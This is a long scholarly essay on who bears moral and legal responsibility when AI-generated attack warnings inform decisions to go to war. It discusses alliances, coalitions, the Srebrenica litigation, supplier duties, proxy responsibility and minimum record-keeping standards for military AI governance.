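When a member vetoes a decision, it may be better to say that the UN remains a moral agent but loses control over the vetoed question. It seems odd that an organisation could stop being a moral agent whenever one ambassador votes no, since a company whose board is deadlocked over a merger still has duties to its staff. The UN would likewise keep the duties that a veto does not affect, such as checking the information its officials circulate.

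NATO decides by consensus, without a vote, so any ally can block a decision. That makes it a doubtful case on Erskine's criteria, and she says only that it "perhaps" qualifies. In practice, allies let through policies they dislike. Most Greeks opposed the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, but their government did not block it. NATO also has a permanent staff and military command, so it can carry out decisions better than most international organisations.

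The African Union has stronger formal powers. Its founding treaty lets it intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, and its heads of state can decide this by a two-thirds majority. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council authorised a force of 5,000 for Burundi, where political killings were increasing. Burundi's government refused to accept the troops, and the following month the heads of state declined to send them, although they could lawfully have done so without Burundi's consent.

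Sceptics conclude from cases like these that such organisations are instruments of their members. The philosopher Stephanie Collins sets out their arguments in *Collective Responsibility and International Relations*. Chris Brown says that the Security Council's authorisations come from political calculations of interest, not from any moral judgment by the Council as a body. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, points out that organisations depend on their members to agree on decisions and carry them out.

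Collins replies that individuals face similar limits. People depend on their later selves to carry out their decisions, and their desires can stop them from considering what is right. She adds that even the most powerful state cannot be sure of getting the decision it wants from an organisation, and that members often do things they would not have done without the organisation. On her account, an organisation is a moral agent if it has its own way of making decisions and lets its members bring moral reasons into those decisions.

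Brown's objection is the weaker of the two. Ministers also vote out of self-interest, but this does not show that their state has no position of its own. Evans's point does limit what an organisation can be blamed for. If no member will provide troops, the organisation is not at fault for failing to send them, though it may be at fault for promising protection it knew it could not give.

### Coalitions and the "international community"

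A coalition of the willing is a temporary group of states, sometimes joined by other organisations, that forms in response to one crisis and acts outside the control of any standing body. In *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect*, Erskine (2014) argues that such a coalition is not a moral agent. Its members bargain, and the result does not bind those who disagree. It also usually does not exist until the crisis has begun, so nobody could have given it a duty to prevent the crisis. Even its membership can be uncertain. In March 2003 the White House listed 49 states in its coalition against Iraq, and Costa Rica objected to being included.

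The "international community" has no procedure for making decisions, yet a 1999 UN report said that it must, as a whole, accept its share of responsibility for the Srebrenica massacre. Collins objects that a mere collection of states cannot bear responsibility, though the Security Council and the UN Secretariat can. Blaming all states together also makes it harder to ask which governments refused to send troops.

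The duties therefore fall on individual states and organisations. To explain these duties, Erskine borrows an example from the philosopher Virginia Held. Three strangers see a building collapse on a man. They could free him if they worked together, but they argue about how, and he bleeds to death. Held thinks they can be blamed for failing to agree on a way of deciding. Erskine finds this too lenient, because if any plan was better than none, each of them should have given way. She thinks Held's conclusion fits states better, because a wrong move in an international crisis can make things worse, and crises often develop slowly enough for states to organise themselves.

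Erskine infers that when no standing organisation can stop a mass atrocity, states that could stop it together have a duty to form a coalition. She also doesn't think that sharing a task dilutes responsibility for it. Since each member can achieve more with the others than alone, we can expect more of each. The same reasoning should make states more careful about joining a war. An ally that lends an airfield may make possible a strike that the attacker could not have carried out alone, and the ally is not excused because it fired nothing itself.

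Erskine's argument assumes that states know an atrocity is under way or about to begin. If their evidence is an AI forecast, they first have to establish how often such forecasts are wrong, because a false forecast could bring a coalition together as quickly as a true one. Erskine acknowledges the related danger that states may use the duty to intervene as a pretext for bypassing the UN.

Collins thinks some coalitions are moral agents. In *Are "Coalitions of the Willing" Moral Agents?* (2014), a reply to Erskine on the Ethics & International Affairs website, she imagines that the United States, Saudi Arabia and Turkey intervene in Syria and must choose a commander. Each wants its own general and ranks a General Texas second, so they settle on him. His careless orders kill many people. Each state can truthfully say that it would have chosen someone else, so Collins blames the coalition for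 the appointment.

But each government could have refused to take part under a general whose failings it could foresee. They are all to blame for accepting him, and it is unclear what blame is left for the coalition. Collins is more persuasive when she argues that informal bargaining cannot disqualify coalitions, since states also make many decisions that way. NATO does too. A better reason to treat NATO differently is that it lasts. Its staff can record a false alarm and change their procedures before the next one, whereas a coalition may break up before anyone learns the alarm was false.

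### Authorising, informing, commanding and standing by

In 2011 the UN's International Law Commission completed a set of articles on the responsibility of international organisations, modelled on its rules for states. The articles are not a treaty, and courts have had few chances to apply them. As with states, an organisation is responsible when an act is attributable to it and breaches its international obligations. Membership alone does not make a state responsible for what an organisation does, but the state may be responsible if it knowingly helps with the wrong, directs it, or uses the organisation to evade its own obligations. An organisation and a state can both be responsible for the same act.

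An organisation's responsibility depends on what it contributed. If it authorises its members to do something it could not lawfully do itself, it is responsible if they do it because of the authorisation. In the false-warning case, the cabinet would probably have struck without the alliance's support, so the alliance might not be liable under this rule. It could still be to blame for encouraging a strike based on evidence it had not examined.

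An organisation that supplies intelligence for an unlawful attack is responsible for assisting only if it knew the circumstances that made the attack unlawful. A headquarters that carelessly passed on a false alert would not have known those circumstances, so it would probably escape liability, much as a careless minister might escape conviction for aggression.

When a state lends troops to an organisation but keeps some authority over them, their conduct is attributable to the organisation if the organisation has effective control over that conduct. Control can change quickly, so lawyers have to ask who held it at each stage of an operation.

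Failing to act is a breach only if there was a duty to act. In a case between Bosnia and Serbia, the International Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. Better forecasting could make that duty begin earlier. A foreign ministry that receives a reliable warning of massacres, from software or another source, can no longer say that nobody could have known. The state would not necessarily have to use force, since it may have other ways to prevent the killing.

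### Srebrenica

After peacekeepers failed to protect people in the Bosnian town of Srebrenica during a war, courts had to decide which acts were attributable to the UN and which to the state that had sent the troops. The case involved no AI, but it shows how difficult it is to divide responsibility between an organisation and its members.

In April 1993 the Security Council demanded that everyone treat Srebrenica, which Bosnian Serb forces had surrounded, as a "safe area". The Council did little to make it safe, as the facts in the judgment of the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) show. The UN commander estimated that deterring attacks on the safe areas would take about 34,000 more troops. The Secretary-General described a "light option" of around 7,600, which could not completely guarantee the areas' defence but matched what members were likely to provide. The Council chose the light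 option. It relied on the threat of air power, but a request for close air support had to pass through several UN headquarters and then get NATO's approval.

Bosnian Serb forces took Srebrenica on 11 July 1995. Over the following days they murdered more than 8,000 Muslim men and boys. About 25,000 people had fled to the Dutch UN battalion, known as Dutchbat, some into its compound and others to an area next to it.

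Relatives of Srebrenica victims sued the UN and the Netherlands, which had lent it troops, in Dutch courts. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the UN was immune from suit, and the European Court of Human Rights later held that this did not violate the relatives' right to a fair hearing. Under a 1946 convention, the UN is supposed to offer another way to settle private claims against it, but it never set up a claims commission for Srebrenica, so the relatives could pursue only the Netherlands.

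The Dutch courts first held the state responsible for three deaths. According to Amnesty International's *Netherlands Supreme Court hands down historic judgment over Srebrenica genocide*, the victims were Rizo Mustafić, an electrician, and the father and brother of Dutchbat's interpreter, Hasan Nuhanović. Dutch soldiers had sent them out of the compound despite having seen Bosnian Serb forces mistreat or kill men outside. In its 2013 ruling on the case, the Supreme Court accepted that international law can attribute the same conduct to both the UN and a state.

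The Mothers of Srebrenica foundation brought a much broader case. As Rechtspraak's *The Netherlands partially liable for losses of Mothers of Srebrenica* (2017) explains, the Hague Court of Appeal held the Dutch state liable for 30 per cent of the losses suffered by the relatives of about 350 men who had been inside the compound. The court rejected liability for what Dutchbat did before the town fell, because the battalion was then acting only within the UN's chain of command.

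The Supreme Court kept that division in 2019 but cut the figure to 10 per cent. Its summary, *Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case* (2019), says that the state gained effective control over Dutchbat's conduct once it and the UN had decided to evacuate the refugees. On 13 July, Dutchbat knew that the men were in serious danger. The Bosnian Serbs did not know about the 350 men in the compound, and Dutchbat wrongly failed to offer these men the choice of staying. The court thought the men would almost certainly have been discovered even if they had stayed, and that effective help from abroad was unlikely, so it put their chance of escape at 10 per cent. RNZ (2019), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that the ruling gave no details of how the court had calculated this.

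The 10 per cent is the chance of survival that the men lost. It is not the Dutch share of the blame, and the court did not calculate a share for the UN. If a family's loss came to €100,000, the Dutch state would owe €10,000, because the court thought the man would most likely have been killed anyway. Across 350 men, a 10 per cent chance means 35 expected survivors, but their fates were closely linked, so the likelier outcomes were that nearly all of them would have lived or nearly all would have died. The 10 per cent figure does not make the failure to offer the men a choice only a tenth as blameworthy.

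The court also found that Dutchbat did nothing wrong by continuing to help with the evacuation outside the compound, where the Bosnian Serbs would have taken the men anyway. A minister might similarly excuse her vote for war by saying that the others would have voted for it without her. The soldiers' excuse is much better, because by staying they could keep women and children from being trampled.

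Immunity kept the UN out of court, but it doesn't settle whether the UN was to blame. Anthony Lang, whose work Collins discusses, holds the Security Council responsible for creating safe areas that it left unprotected. The members that refused to send enough troops were also at fault, but the Council still shares the blame because it knew roughly how many troops to expect and could have told the people of Srebrenica how little protection they would provide.

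The UN commissioned reports on its own conduct in Srebrenica and during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Erskine describes these reports, and the reforms that followed, as evidence that an international organisation can learn even if its members have not. But an organisation can still need its members' help to correct the mistakes it recognises, and in 2009 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon noted that many of the recommendations had not been fully implemented.

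### The alliance and the shared alert

NATO's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 was an example of careful support. The next day its council agreed to treat them as an attack on every member if they proved to have been directed from abroad. American officials then briefed the allies on classified evidence, and the alliance removed the condition on 2 October. If the alliance in the false-warning case had attached a similar condition, someone would have had to show it the evidence before it gave full support.

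Allies cannot always check the intelligence they receive from one another. Before the invasion of Iraq, American agencies relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, for claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Germany's intelligence service interviewed him and passed on reports, but largely kept American officers from questioning him. It also warned the CIA that it could not verify his account. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the claims, which turned out to be false, to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

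A shared AI system could make it harder for allies to check the intelligence they use in deciding whether to go to war. One ally may own the satellite images and refuse to reveal how it obtained them, another may have trained the model, and the supplier may keep its methods confidential. The alliance's headquarters could then send every member an assessment that none of them can check, even those that contributed to it.

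Agreement among allies is weaker evidence if they all use the same system. Suppose five allies each ran their own warning system, with independent errors and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in any quiet period. All five would raise a false alarm together about once in 3.2 million quiet periods (0.05⁵). If they all relied on one shared system with the same error rate, they would all receive a false alarm once in 20 quiet periods. A prime minister may be very reassured to hear that four allies have reached the same conclusion, even though all five governments are relying on one source.

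NATO uses an AI system across its military command. In March 2025 its communications agency bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's operations. According to NATO, the purchase took only six months, and the command planned to begin using the system within 30 days. NATO's announcement said the system would help staff combine intelligence, identify targets, plan operations and make decisions faster, partly by using large language models, but it gave no error rates.

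This is evidence about the conduct of war, because NATO presents Maven as a system for fighting, not for deciding whether to fight. There is no public evidence that its output has influenced a decision to start a war. But a command that uses software to follow troop movements in peacetime may well report those movements to the ambassadors who would have to agree on a response. Under the AI principles that NATO allies adopted in 2021, systems should be traceable and reliable. By that standard, staff who report an AI-generated warning should at least say where it came from and how often such warnings have been false.

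The policy briefs that Erskine edited contain advice for allies that share such systems. Deeks suggests that the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, test their AI systems together, both as partners and as opponents. Benjamin Zala wants states to assess the risks of AI in early-warning intelligence, including intelligence from allies that have no nuclear weapons. A small ally could hardly run such tests alone, so if it has to rely on a shared system, the alliance has a duty to test that system on its behalf.

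The faults of the alliance and its members in the false-warning case would depend on what each of them did:

| The alliance's part | When the organisation is at fault | When members are at fault |
|---|---|---|
| It endorsed the strike | Its staff presented the alert as established fact | They agreed without asking how reliable the alert was |
| It supplied the alert | It had not tested the system, or left out the error rates | The member that owned the data hid its weaknesses |
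| It commanded the forces | Its commanders ignored good reasons to stop and check | They could have withdrawn their troops but did not |
| It stayed silent | Its staff doubted the alert and told nobody | They knew of the doubts and blocked a discussion |

Several of these faults could occur together, and one would not excuse another. People in the neighbouring country would still find it hard to sue the alliance. A 1951 agreement gives NATO, for example, immunity from most legal proceedings, so they might have to sue its member states instead, as relatives of Srebrenica victims sued the Netherlands.

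### Rules for weapons and rules for decisions

Organisations can also reduce the danger by setting rules in advance. Erskine and Miller find that international talks on military AI have concentrated on weapons and largely neglected decisions to start wars. One reason they give is that software advising a cabinet does not look like a weapon, and similar software has civilian uses. Another is that governments keep these deliberations secret and don't want outsiders to restrict them. They add that the use of AI in such decisions is still largely speculative, so it is easy to overlook.

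Early international agreements on military AI focused on weapons. The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in February 2023, led to an American-sponsored declaration that 51 countries had signed by November. Erskine and Miller say the declaration treats military AI almost entirely as a matter of weapons. A UN General Assembly resolution that December dealt with lethal autonomous weapons.

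The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, went a little further. It produced the Blueprint for Action, the non-binding document in which 61 states called for human control over nuclear decisions. Erskine and Miller note that it mentions intelligence and command as well as weapons, warns that AI could cause miscalculation and make conflict more likely, and refers to the UN Charter. The United States and Britain were among its supporters, but support for the process has since fallen. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed the declaration. The United States and China did not endorse it.

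In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the General Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect views on what military AI means for international peace and security, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. His report of June 2025 summarised the replies and listed existing and proposed rules. In late 2025 the Assembly called for informal talks on the subject in Geneva in 2026. It also adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which bears more directly on decisions to use force, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

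Separate talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. A group of experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, and the convention's members are due to consider its work at a review conference in November 2026. As of early October 2026, they had not agreed on any binding rules. Even a successful treaty would not cover software used to warn a cabinet of an imminent attack, because such software is not a conventional weapon.

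States that block rules bear most of the blame for the lack of them, because an organisation cannot adopt a treaty that its members refuse. The UN still has a duty to do what it can without unanimous consent, such as keeping decisions to start wars on the agenda and publishing proposals that governments would have to reject openly.

Rules about the information states send one another would be easier to enforce than rules about what ministers may consider in private, because other states could not see whether ministers had complied. Members of an alliance could agree to label any warning that relies on AI, disclose the system's false-alarm rate, and say whether anyone has confirmed the warning from an independent source. An ally that received an unlabelled warning could refuse to act on it until the sender explained where it came from.

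## Suppliers, oversight bodies and records

Members of an alliance can agree to disclose how often their AI warnings are wrong, but only if someone has measured it. In the false-warning case, much of what matters happens years before the alert, when a firm builds the system and officials install it. Several writers therefore want to settle at that stage who will answer for the system's part in a decision. Investigators also need a way to find out later what part the system played.

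### Developers, integrators and users

In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) divide the people involved with an AI system into three groups. Developers create the system, integrators fit it into an organisation with existing procedures, and users are the leaders and advisers who rely on its output. Some people belong to more than one group. Integrators may be project managers, engineers, lawyers or interface designers. An earlier version of the article, *Integrators at War* (2025), observes that people usually blame failures on "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators.

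One of their examples involves no AI. In March 2025 senior US officials discussed an imminent attack in Yemen on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The group accidentally included a journalist because an official's phone had saved the journalist's number under another contact's name. The encryption worked, but nobody had done the integrator's job of checking whether ordinary phones were suitable for planning a military operation.

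Ideally, integrators take part from the first discussion of what an AI system is for. They tell developers what conditions to expect, train the users, and plan how the organisation will cope if someone has to switch the system off. In the false-warning case, the three groups would know and control different things:

| Group | What it knows best | What it controls | How it could be at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
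| Developers | How the system performed in tests, and on what data | Training and testing | They never measured the false-alarm rate, or hid it |
| Integrators | Which sources feed the system, and who sees its alerts | Displays, routing and staff training | The screen showed "90 per cent" without saying what it measured |
| Users | The political situation and the other evidence | Whether to ask questions, wait or strike | They treated the alert as proof |

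This division helps assign responsibility when a cabinet counts the same intercepted order twice. The developers know that the system reads intercepts, and the analysts know where the order came from, but perhaps nobody knows both. If an integrator's job is to trace which sources the system has already used, she should have caught the mistake. If nobody has that job, the officials who planned the installation are at fault for leaving it out.

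Müller and his co-authors think integrating AI advice on war is harder than integrating codes, because users find out when an enemy has broken a code, whereas nobody can know what would have happened without a war. They are right about alerts that lead to a strike. But if a government waits after an alert and no attack comes, it has some evidence that the alert was false, though its own precautions may have deterred an attack. Integrators who counted the alerts would notice within several years that most came to nothing.

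### What a supplying firm owes

Large AI companies now sell to armed forces after avoiding such work for years. Erskine and Miller report that OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, but still forbade using its models to develop weapons. That November, Anthropic agreed with the data firm Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to provide its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies, and Meta opened its Llama models to similar customers. Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. The companies say they are protecting democracies in a race with China. Erskine and Miller reply that the companies also benefit from this story because it helps them resist regulation.

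A supplier's promises to its customers are more relevant to its responsibility for a war than its commercial motive, which doesn't make it responsible. Palantir said its partnership with Anthropic would help officials "in their decision-making processes". A firm that sells a model for that purpose cannot later claim it had no reason to consider how officials would use the model's answers.

A supplier owes its customer at least honest error rates, a description of the conditions in which it measured them, and a list of uses it has not tested. These duties continue after the sale because the product changes. Suppose an update to the alert system raises its detection rate from 90 to 95 per cent and its false-alarm rate from 5 to 10 per cent. The system now misses half as many attacks, but if the neighbour prepares an attack in 1 per cent of periods, the chance that an alert is correct falls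 from 15 per cent to about 9. The firm could truthfully advertise only the first change, but it should report both, and officials should test the new version before relying on it.

Secrecy limits what a supplier can do, since a government might not say what it uses the software for. The supplier can still ask, and it can state in the contract which uses it considers unsafe. If it learns of a dangerous use and says nothing, it shares the fault.

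The law puts little pressure on suppliers. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) discuss Israel's use of AI to recommend targets in Gaza. They want judges to adapt command responsibility and accessory liability, which covers people who help others to commit crimes, instead of using strict liability. Their subject is the conduct of war. Accessory liability would rarely apply to a supplier whose system helped to start a war, because only people who control or direct a state's actions can be guilty of aggression. American judges at Nuremberg acquitted executives of the industrial firms IG Farben and Krupp of aggression, although they convicted many of them of plunder or of using slave labour.

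In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military suppliers from some civil lawsuits over faulty designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications and the equipment met them. The supplier must also have warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This gives a firm a reason to disclose known dangers but not to look for unknown ones. A buyer can correct this by requiring tests in the contract.

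### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department quarrelled over whether a supplier may restrict what a government does with its model. The department wanted its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give up exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that current models were too unreliable to run weapons without human involvement, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI could do.

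The department answered that it had no interest in using AI in either way and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to letting any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

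Both sides had reasonable concerns. Voters cannot remove a company's directors, so a firm should not choose which wars a country fights. But no firm is obliged to sell a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons concerned what the models could reliably do, not the merits of a particular war. If a supplier withdrew a warning system during a crisis, it could leave a government unable to detect an attack, so the supplier and the government should agree on limits before anyone depends on the system.

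Neither of Anthropic's exceptions would have prevented the false-warning strike. The ban on fully autonomous weapons would apply if the system launched missiles by itself, but not if it advised a cabinet. Amodei's statement listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the work that Claude already did for the government. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026), a post on an international criminal law blog, mentions reports that the US military used Claude in operations linked to Iran and in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Even if accurate, the reports do not show that Claude advised anyone on whether to begin those operations.

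### Taking responsibility for a machine

Contracts between a firm and a government do not settle who should answer to everyone else for the system's output. Mitja Sienknecht's *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024) proposes proxy responsibility, in which a person or body takes responsibility for decisions made by something that cannot itself be responsible. Parents do something similar when they pay for a window their small child has broken.

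Sienknecht, in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, suggests adding an AI oversight body to a state's process for deciding on war. The body would create the conditions under which individuals could fairly take on proxy responsibility, but would not take the blame itself. Erskine and Miller describe it as advisory.

In the false-warning case, a named official on this body might have to confirm that the alert was fit for the cabinet to consider. Having to defend the alert in person would give her a strong reason to find out the error rates. She could also tell ministers who believed that an attack was coming.

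To do this properly, she would need access to the system, its test results and the sources behind each alert, with enough technical staff to examine them. She would also need to reach the cabinet directly, so that nobody could cut her doubts from the briefing. In peacetime she should be able to suspend a system that failed its tests.

It is harder to decide whether the official who certifies the alert should be able to stop a strike. If she can only advise, the ministers may ignore her, and it would be unfair to blame her for what they do. But letting her veto a war would allow an unelected official to prevent a country from defending itself. Under a compromise, she would be responsible for certifying the alert and the ministers for the decision to strike. If she refused to certify it, they could not cite it as evidence, but they could still act on intercepted orders or reports from the border.

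A government might not need a new oversight body. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which deals with AI in cyber operations, notes that democracies already have oversight bodies that receive classified material, and asks whether their legal powers cover records of decisions to deploy AI. An existing committee would have experience of handling secrets but might lack people who could test software. Ministers could treat either body's approval as an excuse, even though certifying that a system works as specified does not settle whether a 15 per cent chance of an attack justifies killing people.

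### Whether acceptance can create blame

Suppose an official agrees in advance to take responsibility for an AI system. She later certifies one of its alerts after making every sensible check, and the alert turns out to rest on a forgery that nobody could have detected. Her agreement obliges her to explain what happened, and perhaps to resign or help put things right. But it cannot make her blameworthy if she did nothing wrong, and neither can the rules that Patrick Taylor Smith proposes for assigning responsibility.

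Accepting the post can still affect an official's blame indirectly. It gives her a duty to investigate that other officials lack, so she may be negligent in failing to learn something that they would be excused for not knowing. She may also be to blame for accepting the post if she knew that nobody had tested the system.

In their 2022 work on autonomous weapons, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a stronger claim about accepting responsibility. According to Chomanski's *A Moral Bind?* (2023), they would allow such a weapon only if someone knowingly accepts responsibility beforehand for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. They call this a moral gambit because the person hopes nothing will go wrong but agrees to take the blame if it does.

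Taddeo and Blanchard insist that a person must accept responsibility willingly and as an individual. They reject the idea that it comes automatically with high office, because this could identify a culprit without showing any connection between the harm and that person's choices. Sienknecht's proposal faces this objection if a government simply assigns proxy responsibility to whoever holds a certain post. The proposal can meet it if the official may refuse the responsibility and has real power over how others use the system.

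The gambit is better at making someone answerable for the result than at making her blameworthy. We could blame the gambler for taking an unreasonable risk even without her consent, and if the risk was reasonable, her consent only makes her answerable.

Taddeo and Blanchard permit it only for non-lethal weapons, such as those that disable equipment. With lethal weapons, the person would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians have a right not to be attacked, and even soldiers, who accept that the enemy may kill them, do not accept being killed by a machine's unintended behaviour.

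They classify a weapon by the purpose of its use and not by its effects, which makes a warning system hard to classify. The system in the false-warning case is not a weapon and has no lethal purpose, but an error in it could kill thousands, so the reason for the limit applies to it more strongly than to many weapons. On that reasoning, no official may act on an unpredictable alert when the result could be a war, even if she sincerely offers to take the blame. She could accept responsibility for using the system to decide where to point a satellite, because a mistake would only waste time.

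### What happens to the person who accepts

Chomanski doubts that armed forces would hold anyone to such a promise. His main example, from the conduct of war, is an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 that killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine others, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake but punished nobody. Chomanski also quotes a 2014 Amnesty International report on Afghanistan, which criticised a system in which commanders decide whether to prosecute their own troops. If institutions are this lenient about deaths that make headlines, he sees little reason to expect them to be stricter when an AI system causes damage that few people notice.

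His second worry is the reverse, that people who expected punishment would become too cautious. He compares them with officials at the US Food and Drug Administration, who face more blame for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one. Henry Miller, a former official there, recalled that his team was ready to recommend a new form of insulin after four months, at a time when reviews averaged two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

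With attack warnings, the pressure may run the other way. Suppose an official recommends whichever course she expects to bring her less blame. If people would blame her equally for an unprovoked strike and for a missed attack, she recommends a strike when the chance of an attack is above 50 per cent. In general, the threshold is:

blame for an unprovoked strike ÷ (blame for an unprovoked strike + blame for a missed attack)

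An official who wants to minimise her expected blame would recommend a strike only if the alert were likely enough to be correct. If an unprovoked strike would bring her ten times as much blame as a missed attack, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If a missed attack would bring ten times as much, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and she would recommend a strike on an alert that is only 15 per cent likely to be correct. Officials may well fear a missed attack more, because victims of an unprovoked strike live abroad and have no vote. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, an Israeli commission of inquiry recommended removing the head of military intelligence.

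Chomanski asks governments to consider which kind of error their accountability rules encourage, but he does not conclude that they should abandon accountability. An oversight body could reduce the pressure toward one kind of error by judging officials on their reasoning at the time and investigating missed attacks and false alarms in the same way.

### Scapegoats

A government that has named one responsible person may be tempted to stop looking for others. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. According to an essay on AIhub, the human operator absorbs the blame in the same way when an automated system fails.

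In 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its backup driver was watching a television programme on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, though American accident investigators criticised its weak safety culture as well as her inattention. The driver was at fault, but her conviction did not address the responsibility of the people who had designed a job in which someone would predictably stop paying attention.

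*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on civilian deaths in war, argues that an army may "cook" good people by putting them in impossible decision-making environments. It distinguishes them from the "bad apples" who commit crimes and the "mad" people who cannot be held responsible. The chapter also warns that those who create, deploy and maintain the systems may face little accountability.

The AIhub essay adds that operators also correct many errors before anyone notices, and the machine gets the credit. This could badly mislead a government about how reliable a system is. Suppose the analysts in the false-warning case quietly discard 40 of the 50 false alerts that the system raises in 990 quiet periods. Officials who see only the alerts that reach the cabinet will count 10 false alarms and put the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent instead of 5. If they then dismiss some of the analysts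 because the system seems reliable, false alarms will reach the cabinet more often, and the remaining analysts will probably take the blame.

Proxy responsibility is fair only if it makes an additional person answerable while everyone else remains responsible. The certifying official should be able to refuse to certify without losing her career, and an inquiry should examine who appointed her and what resources she had. Taddeo and Blanchard would not accept that a junior officer who signs because her superior expects it has taken a moral gambit.

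### Proof when the documents are missing

An inquiry can apply a fair division of responsibility only if it can find out what happened. Sarah Logan, a political scientist at the Australian National University, notes that governments usually produce documents when they deliberate about war, and that investigators use them to hold people to account. Her abstract in the university's *Discussing AI, Automated Systems, and the Future of War Seminar Series* argues that AI does not produce documents of this type. Logan's remedy draws on international criminal courts, especially the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which apportioned responsibility without complete records or absolute certainty. The more usual remedy is to make the software more transparent.

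The tribunal's judges could admit any relevant evidence they thought had value as proof. At the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, prosecutors used intercepted radio conversations and aerial photographs of disturbed earth to reconstruct the Srebrenica killings. The killers had moved many bodies to new graves to hide them, but soil, shell cases and blindfolds linked these graves to the original ones. The judges convicted Krstić of genocide in 2001. In 2004, the appeal judges reduced the conviction to aiding and abetting genocide, because the evidence showed that he knew others intended to destroy the targeted group but not that he shared their intention.

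Investigators of the false-warning war could work in a similar way. If the cabinet kept no minutes, they could still use training slides, emails, contracts, visitors' logs and the testimony of junior staff. Suppose the false-alarm rate appeared in four briefings, and a minister read about half of her briefings. If her reading of each was independent of the others, the chance that she missed all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. That might persuade a parliamentary inquiry that she knew, but it should not be enough by itself to convict her of a crime, because she may have skipped all four for the same reason. The Yugoslavia tribunal allowed judges to infer guilt from circumstantial evidence only when no other conclusion was reasonable.

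Logan's approach works best for questions about people. Witnesses can establish that nobody asked for the error rates, which is enough to show negligence even if the reason for the alert remains unknown. The approach works less well for the software, because an engineer who overwrites an old version of a model may leave nothing for investigators to examine. Circumstantial evidence may never settle whether the supplier built the system badly or an enemy corrupted its data.

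The LawPod podcast episode *AI, Accountability, and Civilian Harm*, which is about the conduct of war, uses the term "triple black box" for the combination of diffused responsibility with the secrecy and opacity that Deeks describes. A court can order the release of a secret file and a government can name a responsible official, but neither step can recover an output that nobody saved.

### Minab and the strikes in Iraq

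Two cases from the conduct of war show how easily people confuse missing evidence with missing responsibility. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a strike hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials said that more than 150 people died, most of them children. In March, American news organisations reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States probably responsible. According to these reports, officers had relied on outdated information about a neighbouring naval base, which had once included the school's site.

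The US commander acknowledged that his forces used AI in the war, but that does not establish that an AI system selected the school. Outdated information could have caused errors by people, software or both. The case also provides no evidence about how the American government decided to attack Iran.

The other case concerns earlier American strikes in Iraq. The US military reportedly said it could not determine whether AI had played a part in them. If that report is accurate, the military also could not say how much its staff had relied on the software, and outsiders are even less likely to find out.

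Neither case shows that nobody was responsible. Knowing all the facts would close a gap in evidence but not a responsibility gap. At Minab, complete records might show that an officer failed to update a database, that a supervisor skipped a check, or that everyone took proper care and was still mistaken. Only the third finding would leave nobody to blame. Under any of these findings, the conduct of American forces would still count as the conduct of the United States.

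If an armed force cannot say whether it used AI in a strike, it has failed to keep a basic record, and whoever should have ordered that record is responsible for its absence. Otherwise, officials could avoid blame by keeping no records. The same would apply to a cabinet that could not say whether software had drafted the warning it relied on in going to war.

### A minimum standard

Osonde Osoba, another contributor to Erskine and Miller's collection, proposes a minimal governance standard for organisations in which people and AI systems make military decisions together. As Erskine and Miller summarise it, the standard would help society to control these organisations, keep their decisions within international norms, and create an "organisational culture of accountability". Rival states are more likely to accept a minimal standard than a complete code, but officials can satisfy a short list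 of rules without changing how they work.

For the false-warning case, a useful minimum would require the government to do five things before it relied on the system:

- name the people responsible for supplying, installing and certifying it
- test its error rates in conditions like those of a crisis
- state which decisions its alerts may inform, and what independent evidence they require
- preserve each version of the software, with its inputs and outputs
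- record who saw each alert, what they asked, and who disagreed

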